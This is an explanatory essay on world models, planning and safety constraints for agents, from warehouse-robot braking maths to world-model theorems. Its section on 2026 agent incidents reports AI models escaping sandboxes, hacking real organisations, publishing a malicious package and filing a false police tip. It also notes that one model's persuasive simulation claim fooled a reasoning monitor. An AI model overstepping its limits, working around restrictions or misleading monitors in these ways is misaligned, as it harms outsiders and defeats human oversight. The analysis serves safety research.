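# Do planning agents need detailed world models to act safely?

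## What do "world model", "planning" and "safe" mean here?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program or a driverless car. Some agents plan by predicting what several courses of action would lead to and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. The predictions come from a world model, which predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik. In 1943, before artificial intelligence was a field, he proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions there first.

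The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that an agent is dangerous if it cannot predict the results of its actions. But the physical world is too intricate to simulate exactly, and a planner has to run its model many times for every decision. The question is therefore how much an agent must predict to act safely, and how accurately. A warehouse robot is a convenient test case because simple arithmetic determines much of what it must do.

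### A robot in an aisle

The robot is 0.6 m wide and drives at 2 m/s along the aisles, where people also walk. When an obstacle appears, the brakes take 0.25 s to engage and then slow the robot by 2 m/s every second. The robot travels 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 m before braking starts and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m while braking, so it needs 1.5 m and 1.25 s to stop.

The state, written s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, the weight of its load, and where each person is and how they are moving. An action, written a, is something the agent can choose, here a command to the motor, brakes and steering. The robot receives an observation, such as a laser scan, rather than the state itself. For example, a person behind the end of a shelf is part of the state but does not appear in the scan.

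The same action in the same state can lead to different next states, since a person nearby may walk on or stop. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. If eight in ten walkers walk on when a robot approaches and two stop, P assigns 0.8 to the states where the walker is one pace further on and 0.2 to those where the walker has stopped. A world model is anything that estimates P, or at least predicts a likely s′.

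Researchers use the term more loosely than that. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, including models that predict the next video frame without information about actions. *LaLa-World* (2026) notes that more recent work narrows the term to predictors of future states. For questions of safety, the model's inputs must include the action. Zhu points out that a video predictor without that input averages over the behaviour in its data. If trained on warehouse footage, it may show a robot slowing down near people because the robots in the footage usually did, but it can't predict what would happen if this robot kept its speed.

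### Acting from a rule and acting from a plan

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. An agent that acts from a learned policy, without consulting an explicit world model, is model-free. One way to train such an agent is behaviour cloning, in which engineers record people driving the robot and fit a neural network to reproduce the drivers' choices. Once trained, the network turns a laser scan into a braking command in one pass.

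At decision time, a planner searches over sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, and scores the results. The number of steps it looks ahead is its horizon, H. In robotics, the usual form of planning is model predictive control. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a loop in which the controller optimises a sequence of H commands, applies the first one, and solves the problem again at the next time step from the system's new state.

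Suppose the warehouse robot plans afresh every 0.25 s with a horizon of eight steps, or 2 s. One cycle might go like this.

1. The robot reads its sensors and estimates the state. A person is 4.0 m ahead and walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed that Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives for walking.
2. The planner proposes sequences of actions. Two will do here: hold speed, or brake.
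3. The world model predicts both. If the robot holds speed, the gap closes at 3.6 m/s and contact follows after 1.1 s. If it brakes, it covers 1.5 m before standing still while the person covers 2.0 m, which leaves 0.5 m between them.
4. The planner throws out the first sequence and keeps the second.
5. The robot carries out the first 0.25 s of the plan, reads its sensors again and starts over. If the person has turned into a side aisle by then, the next plan can release the brakes.

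With a horizon of only 0.5 s, the same planner would have wrongly chosen to hold speed, because both sequences still leave more than 2 m of clear floor at that point and holding speed gets the robot to its destination sooner. A cycle later the gap would be down to 3.1 m, but the robot needs 3.5 m to stop ahead of someone walking straight at it (1.5 m for itself and 2.0 m for the walker). It can therefore safely continue at full speed for another 0.25 s only if the gap starts at 4.4 m or more.

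Planners use learned world models in the same loop. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot receives a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted end state is closest to it. The robot performs the first action, and the search begins again. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random sequences, keeps the best, and draws new ones near those. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a planner that scored 9,000 sequences for each decision in a simulated pushing task and succeeded in 96% of trials. When they cut the number to 2,400, the planner chose different actions and still succeeded in 96%. For other combinations of model and task, the number they settled on ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the original, so no single figure applies to all of them. They also measured only task success, so the study doesn't show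 how many sequences a planner must score to find a safe action when only one exists.

### Where the predictions come from

An explicit world model is a separate part of the agent that an engineer can query with a state and an action to get a prediction. An implicit world model is knowledge of consequences contained in a policy, with no separate part to query. An agent can fall between the two. *WMLLM* (2026) studies a policy that itself predicts the relevant outcomes before it acts, without a separate model of the dynamics.

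A simpler warehouse robot might have only one rule, to brake for anything less than 4.4 m ahead. It predicts nothing when it runs, and by the usual definitions it has no explicit world model. But an engineer worked out the 4.4 m in advance by predicting how robots brake and how people walk, and gave the robot only the result.

Explicit models also differ in how they are made. The braking formula above was derived by hand from mechanics, and anyone can check it. Physics engines, the programs that compute how simulated bodies move and collide, apply the same approach to whole scenes. Engineers can instead fit a model to recorded transitions, which control theorists call system identification and machine-learning researchers call learning a dynamics model. Building a model by hand is harder when objects vary a lot, when they touch each other, or when people are involved, and Zhu cites all three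 as reasons why accurate simulators are hard to construct.

In practice, a model can combine the two. Brunke and colleagues split the dynamics into a known part and an uncertain part that the robot learns from data. The uncertain part might include how the weight of a carried load is distributed. A warehouse robot could use mechanics to predict how it brakes when empty and a learned correction for how it brakes when full. Nobody has comparable equations for how pedestrians move. A designer can learn their habits from recordings or, more crudely, assume that they may move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s.

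### Three things people call precision

People who say that planning needs a precise model may mean that each single prediction must be accurate, that the model must be detailed, or that its predictions must stay accurate far into the future. A model can have any of these properties without the others.

One-step accuracy is how close the predicted next state is to the actual one. If the model predicts that the robot will move 0.50 m in 0.25 s and it moves 0.51 m, the error is 1 cm.

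A world model is more detailed when its state makes more distinctions. One model may represent a person as a disc on the floor, while another may include limbs and clothing, down to every pixel in the camera image. Many learned models avoid pixels and predict a latent state, a compressed description that the network learns, which makes planning much faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports about 16 seconds of planning per action for the robot version of V-JEPA 2, which predicts latent states, and about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels under comparable conditions. Both are too slow for the warehouse robot, which travels 32 m in 16 seconds. According to *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026), a model that reconstructs its observations poorly can still be adequate for planning, though "adequate" here means good enough to finish the task.

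The remaining sense is reach, the number of steps over which predictions stay usable. To look several steps ahead, a model uses each prediction as its next input, producing a chain called a rollout. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a predictor, which is accurate over one step, from a simulator. A model qualifies as a simulator only if its rollouts stay usable over H steps, change sensibly when the actions change, and obey the laws of the domain. They add that none of these properties implies the others. Small errors at each step carry into the next prediction, so the Shanghai team warns that a locally accurate model can still fail over a long horizon.

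The Shanghai team also cites benchmarks on which the output of video generators looks better and better but still breaks physical laws. Such a generator might render the print on every carton and then show a person passing through a shelf. A model with almost no detail could be a disc that starts where a person stands and whose radius grows by 1.6 m every second, to cover everywhere they could have walked. The disc doesn't predict where in it the person will be, but it stays correct as long as nobody runs.

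### Cost, and the states to keep out of

A planner ranks plans by their cost. For the robot, this could be the number of seconds it takes to reach the packing station, plus a term for energy use. Brunke and colleagues write the cost as a sum over the steps of the plan and treat safety separately, as constraints on which plans are allowed. The two are kept separate because a planner can trade safety for speed when both are part of the same sum. If a collision adds 1,000 points and each second of delay adds 1, a planner that minimises expected cost will accept a 1% chance of a collision to save eleven seconds.

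Control engineers use "safety" to mean staying out of an unsafe set, the states that the agent must never enter. For the warehouse robot, these are the states in which it is moving and touching a person. Where chance plays a part, a guarantee may be impossible, and the requirement becomes a limit on the probability of entering the unsafe set, such as one in a million per shift.

Such a limit is easy to state badly. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which always hold, from probabilistic constraints, which hold with probability at least p, and soft constraints, which only add a penalty to the objective. A soft constraint therefore lets the agent trade safety against its other goals again. Their probabilistic constraint applies at each time step. A robot that decides four times a second takes 115,200 steps in an eight-hour shift, so with p = 0.999 it could spend about 115 of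 them in unsafe states while still meeting the constraint.

Being outside the unsafe set at the moment is also not enough. An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The robot at full speed with 3.1 m to go is touching nobody, but if the person keeps coming, braking no longer prevents contact. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a safe set more strictly. From every state in the set, some choice of controls must keep the system inside it from then on. The paper's example is a small car on a race track that must keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s. Because the car isn't allowed to stop, a position is safe only if the car can keep steering round the track indefinitely.

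A designer can build this check into a separate component. A safety filter examines each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to the unsafe set. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter needs a monitor to judge the action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a way to switch between the planner and the fallback. On the warehouse robot, the fallback is full braking. The filter allows any action while an oncoming walker is more than 4.4 m away and takes over at shorter distances. It also relies on a world model, but a very small one.

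### What the robot has to predict

Industrial safety engineers already use a model of about this size. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines the protective separation distance as the smallest gap that lets a robot stop before it hits someone. It computes this gap by adding the distances the robot and the person each cover while the robot reacts and then brakes. The warehouse figures give (2 + 1.6) × 0.25 + (1 + 1.6) × 1 = 3.5 m, since the robot averages 1 m/s while braking. The formula then adds margins for the person's reach and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

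So the robot must predict its own braking, which depends on its speed, its load and the grip of the floor. It must also allow for where people could reach in the next 1.25 s. While stopping, it sweeps a strip of floor 0.6 m wide and 1.5 m long, and nobody who starts more than 2.0 m from that strip can walk into it in time. The robot does not need to know which way anyone closer than that will turn. BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* lists, among the changes in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, a calculation for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown.

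To stop, the robot doesn't need to model faces, vest colours, the contents of the shelves, or where anyone will be a minute from now. Planning its route to the packing station requires predictions minutes ahead, but those can be coarse, so some planners predict in layers, with fine steps for the near future and coarse ones for the distant future.

The small model depends on accurate numbers. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 3.75 m in 1.25 s, which raises the gap the robot needs from 3.5 m to 5.25 m. A person who steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead is already within the robot's stopping distance when a scan first detects them. Simulating visible people in more detail doesn't help with this, so the robot has to slow down at shelf ends in case someone is behind them.

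## Is an agent dangerous if it cannot predict what its actions will do?

Yann LeCun thinks an agent needs to predict far more than its own braking distance. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting this way "might be dangerous". LeCun is a professor at New York University and has a commercial interest in the question as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to build agents around world models.

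### LeCun's argument

The slides for that lecture, LeCun's *World Models* (2026), and an earlier position paper, LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), fill in the steps. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. An agent's actions change the world, and some of the changes do harm.
2. An agent that maps each situation straight to an action has no way to imagine what the action will do. LeCun puts agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in this group.
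3. Such an agent avoids only the harms that its training happened to cover.
4. An agent with a world model can work out where an action leads before taking it, even in a situation it has never met.
5. A designer can attach a cost to harmful predicted states, and the planner will then steer away from them.

LeCun concludes that agents that only predict the next action are unsafe, and that agents that search over predicted outcomes can be safe and controllable.

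His example in the 2022 paper is a car taking a bend. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) before it slows down enough not to skid, whereas a teenager learning to drive already knows enough physics to predict the skid.

The claim that an agent "might be dangerous" if it cannot predict what its actions will do is cautious. LeCun went further in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, calling prediction "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". One kind of agent that is reliable without predicting anything would refute that stronger claim, but it would not settle whether planning with guardrails works, which depends on how the guardrails operate.

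### How a guardrail cost enters the plan

LeCun's planner scores the predicted states with two kinds of cost. A task cost measures how far the outcome is from the goal. Guardrail costs measure how dangerous the predicted states are. One way to write the total is

J = T(s_H) + w × [G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_H)]

where s₁ to s_H are the predicted states, T is the task cost, G is a guardrail cost that is zero in acceptable states and positive in dangerous ones, and w is a weight that the designer chooses. The planner looks for the actions that make J smallest.

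Suppose the warehouse robot has to get past someone who is standing still, and its guardrail penalizes clearance below 0.5 m. Squeezing past takes 20 s but leaves only 0.3 m for two of the predicted steps, a shortfall of 0.2 m at each. Going round by the next aisle takes 24 s and keeps well clear. If the task cost is the time in seconds and w is the penalty per metre of shortfall at each step, squeezing past costs 20 + 0.4w and the detour costs 24. These costs are equal at w = 10, so the robot squeezes past when w is lower and goes round when it is higher.

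So a guardrail cost of this kind is a soft constraint, which the robot will breach whenever doing so saves enough time. LeCun could also mean something stricter, because although he calls guardrails "costs", he says that the agent pursues its task "subject to" them, which is how engineers describe hard constraints. A planner that treated guardrails as hard constraints would need a fallback for when every plan breaks one.

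The softer version works better with the search method. LeCun wants every part of the system to be differentiable, so that the planner can calculate how a small change to each command would affect the total cost, then adjust the commands to lower it. A guardrail that jumps from zero to a huge number at the edge of the unsafe set has no slope for this method to follow, so in practice the cost has to start rising some distance before the edge.

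The designer also has to decide what G measures. The 2022 design puts basic costs of this sort in a hard-wired module, the intrinsic cost, so that training can't change the guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of what this module would penalise. But the designer has to think of each harm in advance, or find a general cost that covers harms nobody listed. A planner could predict perfectly that a pallet will block a fire exit and still put it there if no term in J penalises doing so. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that nobody yet knows how to build an intrinsic cost that would make such an agent controllable.

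### Robots that use the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the idea that intelligent action needs an internal model. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that for simple kinds of intelligence, explicit models of the world get in the way. A robot that keeps a map has to build it, update it and reason about it, and the map may be out of date by the time the robot acts, for example because someone has moved a chair. Brooks thought the robot should look again instead, using the world as its own model.

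He built robots in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. On one robot, the bottom layer only avoided contact. It halted the robot if the sonar showed something dead ahead and moved it away if something came close. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. The bottom layer kept running beneath them, so the robot could explore a busy laboratory without a map of the room or a forecast of where people would walk.

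The argument that an agent can act safely without prediction works best for slow machines. With the warehouse robot's brakes, a robot moving at 0.2 m/s stops within 6 cm of noticing an obstacle, so it can stop in time for almost anything it sees. At 2 m/s the same robot needs 1.5 m, so it can no longer wait until an obstacle is close before braking. Whether an agent can safely do without prediction depends on how far the consequences of an action develop before the agent can correct it. Brooks's robots could do so because their mistakes stayed small long enough to be noticed.

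### Reflexes that a designer checked in advance

Fast machines can also have safe reflexes if an engineer has done the predicting. For example, a car travelling at speed v, with a delay d before the brakes bite and a deceleration a, must start emergency braking when a stationary obstacle is still d + v/(2a) seconds away. This time is the stopping distance divided by the speed. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 s and dry-road braking of 8 m/s², it is just under 1.1 s. The car only has to divide the gap by its speed and brake when the result falls to 1.1 s.

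Within the conditions the engineer assumed, this rule is as safe as a planner that simulates the whole stop, and it is faster and easier to check. It is a counterexample to the claim that only agents that predict can be reliable. LeCun could reply that the engineer did the predicting, as with the warehouse robot's 4.4 m rule. But then the requirement is only that somebody predicts the consequences at some point, which is much weaker than requiring a world model inside the agent.

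On ice, the same car might decelerate at only 1 m/s² and would need to brake 7.2 s ahead. If it still brakes at 1.1 s, it hits the obstacle at about 47 km/h. The engineer could set the car to brake 7.2 s ahead in all conditions, but then it would brake for anything within 100 m on a dry summer road, which would make it impractical to drive. A car that estimated the road's grip and predicted its own stopping distance could be safe in both conditions. Braking can also be the wrong response, for example on a level crossing with a train coming.

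Irreversible actions are harder for a reflex to prevent, because a reflex responds to signs of trouble and needs time to act before the harm is done. A robot rolling towards a person has time to detect the person and stop, but a program that deletes a customer database has no such warning, because the first sign of trouble is that the data are gone. A rule can prevent that loss only by blocking the deletion beforehand, which requires the rule's author to have recognised the action as dangerous.

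Some actions cause harm only much later. When the robot parks a pallet in front of a fire exit, every distance its sensors measure is safe, and the pallet may cause no harm for months, until there is a fire. A designer can write a rule for fire exits, but nobody can write one for every arrangement of goods that could someday cause harm. LeCun's case for looking ahead is most convincing for delayed harms like these.

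### Estimating the risk without simulating the path

A safety critic is an option between a fixed reflex and a full simulation. It is a network that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the agent will later enter the unsafe set, without predicting the states in between.

The critic learns from experience by making each estimate agree with the one that follows it:

Q(s,a) ← c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(s′,a′)

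Here c is 1 if the agent is already in the unsafe set and 0 otherwise, s′ is the observed next state, and a′ is the action the agent's policy chooses in s′. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so distant failures count for less.

Suppose that on one pass in 500, somebody steps out from behind the end of a shelf and the robot, driving at full speed, hits them. Ignoring the discount, the critic learns a risk of 0.002 for holding speed right at the corner. The estimate for each step depends on the estimate for the next, so after more passes the critic also assigns a risk of 0.002 to holding speed several metres away. Slowing down leads to fewer collisions, so its estimated risk is lower. If the designer allows a risk of at most 0.001, the robot will slow down before the corner, even though nothing in it represents the person behind the shelf.

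*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a learning method built on this idea. Its model-free version has a critic that estimates risk and two policies. The task policy selects actions to complete the task, and the recovery policy selects the action with the lowest estimated risk.

1. Before the robot learns its task, engineers collect examples of constraint violations under controlled conditions and train the critic on them.
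2. At each step, the task policy proposes an action.
3. If the critic's estimate is within the limit, the robot carries the action out. If it is above the limit, the recovery policy takes over.
4. The critic and both policies learn from what happens. When the recovery policy has stepped in, the task policy records its own proposal alongside the result, so it gradually learns that risky proposals don't get it to the goal.

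The team tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. It had a better ratio of successes to violations than the best of five earlier methods on every task, and on the physical robot the ratio was about three times as good. The earlier methods mostly combined safety and reward in one learning problem. Separating them helped, much as it helps a planner to keep constraints out of the objective it optimizes.

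A critic still has some of a reflex's weaknesses. With γ = 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen 30 steps from now counts as a risk of only 4%, so delayed harm barely affects the critic's estimate unless the designer sets γ very close to 1. More seriously, the critic needs examples of failures to learn to predict them. Engineers can let a small robot bump into boxes to collect examples, but they can't let it crush people. A lack of accidents doesn't prove much either. If the limit is one collision in a million shifts, the robot must work about three million shifts without a collision before engineers can be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

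The best argument for a world model that I can draw from LeCun's premises is about data. A model can learn how people walk and how robots brake from harmless recordings, and a planner can combine the two to predict a collision that has never happened. A critic can't do this because it has no separate knowledge of walking and braking to combine.

LeCun's own design uses all of these methods. It contains a trainable critic that estimates future costs. According to VentureBeat, it also has a fast "Mode 1" that links perception directly to action and a slower mode that plans. In his 2026 slides, LeCun advises using reinforcement learning only when planning fails to produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic.

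### The agent incidents of 2026

A series of incidents with language-model agents in 2026 was a harder test of the argument. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of an isolated test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform (Fortune, 2026). LeCun blamed the design of the sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments for running untrusted programs, rather than the agents' lack of foresight. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

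The two diagnoses, poor foresight and weak containment, are compatible, because an agent without foresight needs a good sandbox more than most. But the foresight diagnosis predicts that the agent will act differently once the consequences are made plain to it, whereas an agent with faulty aims would be expected to carry on anyway. The containment diagnosis fits either result, since a sealed sandbox prevents the harm whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour.

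Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, ran something close to this test in September 2026. It examined four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude was asked to retrieve secret data from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, which is roughly LeCun's view. It then reran the models from points within the original sessions, changed the evidence they saw, and withdrew that description.

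One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was a legitimate target because it shared a name with the fictional one and was reachable over the network. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake was largely about the situation it was in. Better prediction of consequences alone would not have helped, because the model already understood that the target was real.

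Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number it needed to register an email address, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made it more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but the model did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

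Failed prediction doesn't explain that behavior very well. The model arranged a long chain of steps, each preparing for the next, and sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. LeCun argues that such agents cannot make predictions like this about their actions. There is also a theorem that sufficiently general agents must encode a world model, whether or not anyone built one in. Anthropic blames biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

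"Wrong aims" could mislead here, because Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal other than finishing the exercise. In the terms of LeCun's planner, they had a task cost but too small a guardrail cost for harm to outsiders. The incidents therefore support his claim about guardrails better than his claim about prediction. In a later simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Containment was identical for all three, so the difference comes from the models.

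A leaky sandbox is an even weaker explanation for what happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as it then did for all its cyber tests. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Giving the model access was arguably unwise, but it had the same access in the other 34 runs and stayed within the scope.

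The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) did less damage, and one of them fits LeCun's explanation much better. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a police tip form, and the model filled it in. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

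Haiku's instructions, as Bot Mutiny reports them, ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything that could do damage. They didn't cover forms in general. The instructions were a reflex that a designer had checked in advance, and they failed as such reflexes usually do, on a case the designer hadn't thought of. The agent did more or less what it was asked, with live internet access and no barrier between it and the police. We can't tell from the message whether the agent foresaw that an investigator might read it, although "please contact me" suggests that it expected a reader.

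Most of the other cases in the October report look more like Mythos 5. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence", which means working around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude models accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their page-fetching tool. An agent needs some idea of what will work to get past a barrier, which is one reason some researchers regard planning itself as the hazard. Unless their objective also made them respect the barriers, better predictions might have made these agents better at evading them.

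Anthropic first responded with a safety filter. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes it as a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. When the company tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught this behaviour. Another set of monitors, which read the models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had made such a persuasive case for being in a simulation that the monitor accepted the claim and concluded that nobody was being harmed. A filter that relies on the agent's own account of what its actions will do can repeat the agent's mistakes.

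## Do capable agents contain a world model anyway?

Nobody gave the language models in the 2026 incidents a separate world model, yet some of them successfully carried out long sequences of steps. One explanation is that an agent can't become good at many different goals without learning how its surroundings respond to its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this, arguing against Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a model. If general competence always comes with a world model, nobody can build a general agent and avoid the work of modelling the world.

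### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) never change. The agent sees the full state, and it can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and always picks the same action for the same goal and history.

Each goal consists of simple parts, and each part specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Parts can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth n is the largest number of parts that the agent must complete in sequence. For example, the goal of visiting the packing station, then a shelf, then the charger has depth 3. Depth differs from the planning horizon, because a single "eventually"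 part may take a thousand steps to complete.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only n goals of one type.

### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

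Suppose an engineer wants to find out what the warehouse robot's policy encodes about the chance of skidding on a certain wet patch. The policy outputs only actions, so the engineer sets an either-or goal:

- flash the lights first, then brake on the patch 25 times and skid at most k times; or
- sound the horn first, then brake on the patch 25 times and skid more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often it skids, so its only real decision is which bet to take, and its first action reveals its choice. The engineer raises k from zero and notes the value at which the robot switches from the horn to the lights.

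If the true probability is 0.2, the chance of at most four skids is 42% and the chance of at most five is 62%. The best possible agent therefore switches at k = 5, and the engineer recovers the probability as 5/25 = 0.2. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because taking the 42% bet when a 58% bet is available would break its guarantee. When the two bets are closer, an imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces a complete world model.

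Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ)))

where P is the true probability. Each attempt adds two parts to the goal (brake on the patch, then skid or don't) and the opening signal adds one, so 25 attempts make a depth of 51. With δ = 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. For P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105. Even a poor agent has to encode a model this good if its goals are deep enough, since δ = 0.9 gives the same bound at a depth of 451.

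### Rare hazards and irreversible ones

For P = 0.01, the same formula gives an error of at most about 0.021, which is twice the probability, so an estimate of zero is well within the bound. The engineer would in fact get zero, because the chance of no skids in 25 attempts is 78% and the robot would take the "at most k" bet from the start. Even the best possible agent would give this answer for any hazard with a probability below about 2.7%.

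Deeper goals would lower the bound, but only slowly. With δ still at 0.1, the bound falls to half the hazard's probability at a depth of about 880 for a one-in-a-hundred hazard and about nine million for a one-in-a-million hazard. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent need not learn some unlikely transitions. Serious accidents are mostly rare, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned about a rare hazard, though it may have done so anyway, for instance from an accident report.

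The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover irreversible harm. A robot can brake on a wet patch 25 times and return to the starting state after each attempt, but no agent can return to the starting state after killing a person or deleting the only copy of a database.

Full observation is another strong assumption, since the warehouse robot can't see a person behind the end of a shelf. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents to choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The proof relies on the goals having no time limit. A robot that moves at random will eventually brake on the wet patch often enough, even if it never knows where it is, so it only has to know which bet is better.

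Cifuentes points out, however, that the goals must refer to the true states of the world. If they refer to the agent's observations, an agent can be optimal without encoding how the world works, most obviously when every state looks the same to it. A robot whose sensors never register a blocked fire exit could perform optimally on such goals without encoding anything about fire exits.

### Agents with immediate or narrow goals

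Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that pursue only goals the next state must satisfy. Nobody can infer anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. The agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the choices carry no information about them.

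The braking reflexes and Brooks's robots also escape the main theorem, because each pursues a few fixed goals instead of a wide range.

### Recovering models from trained agents

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. They used a simpler set of either-or goals than the proof does. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

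| Maximum goal depth in the questions | 500 steps of experience | 4,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions hardly help with the least experienced agents. This would make sense if those agents had learned the wrong probabilities, since the questions can only recover what an agent has learned. The recovery also worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's error bound uninformative, but the average error still fell as the agents improved.

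However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the questions can recover a model from an agent designed to build one. It isn't evidence that a model-free agent, trained by trial and error, would contain a model of the same quality.

### Accurate only in places

The main reply to the theorem is that no real agent is equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state will exceed any fixed failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This undercuts the most striking reading of the original theorem, that an agent with deep enough goals must have an arbitrarily accurate model, because that reading assumes the failure rate stays fixed as goals get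 deeper.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its estimate of the transition's probability must be accurate, even if its other estimates are wrong. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, their tighter bound limits the error to about 0.043 when P = 0.5 and about 0.013 when P = 0.01, though the second limit is still larger than the hazard's probability.

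This check was tested in a simulated maze with 625 states. With a key and a door placed at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. It wandered and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification. A practical drawback is that engineers need a trustworthy estimate of the true probability before they can certify anything.

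A patchy model is a safety problem when its gaps coincide with the hazards. An agent learns most about the transitions it uses to reach its goals. A warehouse robot might encode the aisles to the packing station accurately but encode almost nothing about the fire exit, because none of its deliveries depend on the exit.

### Containing a model and consulting one

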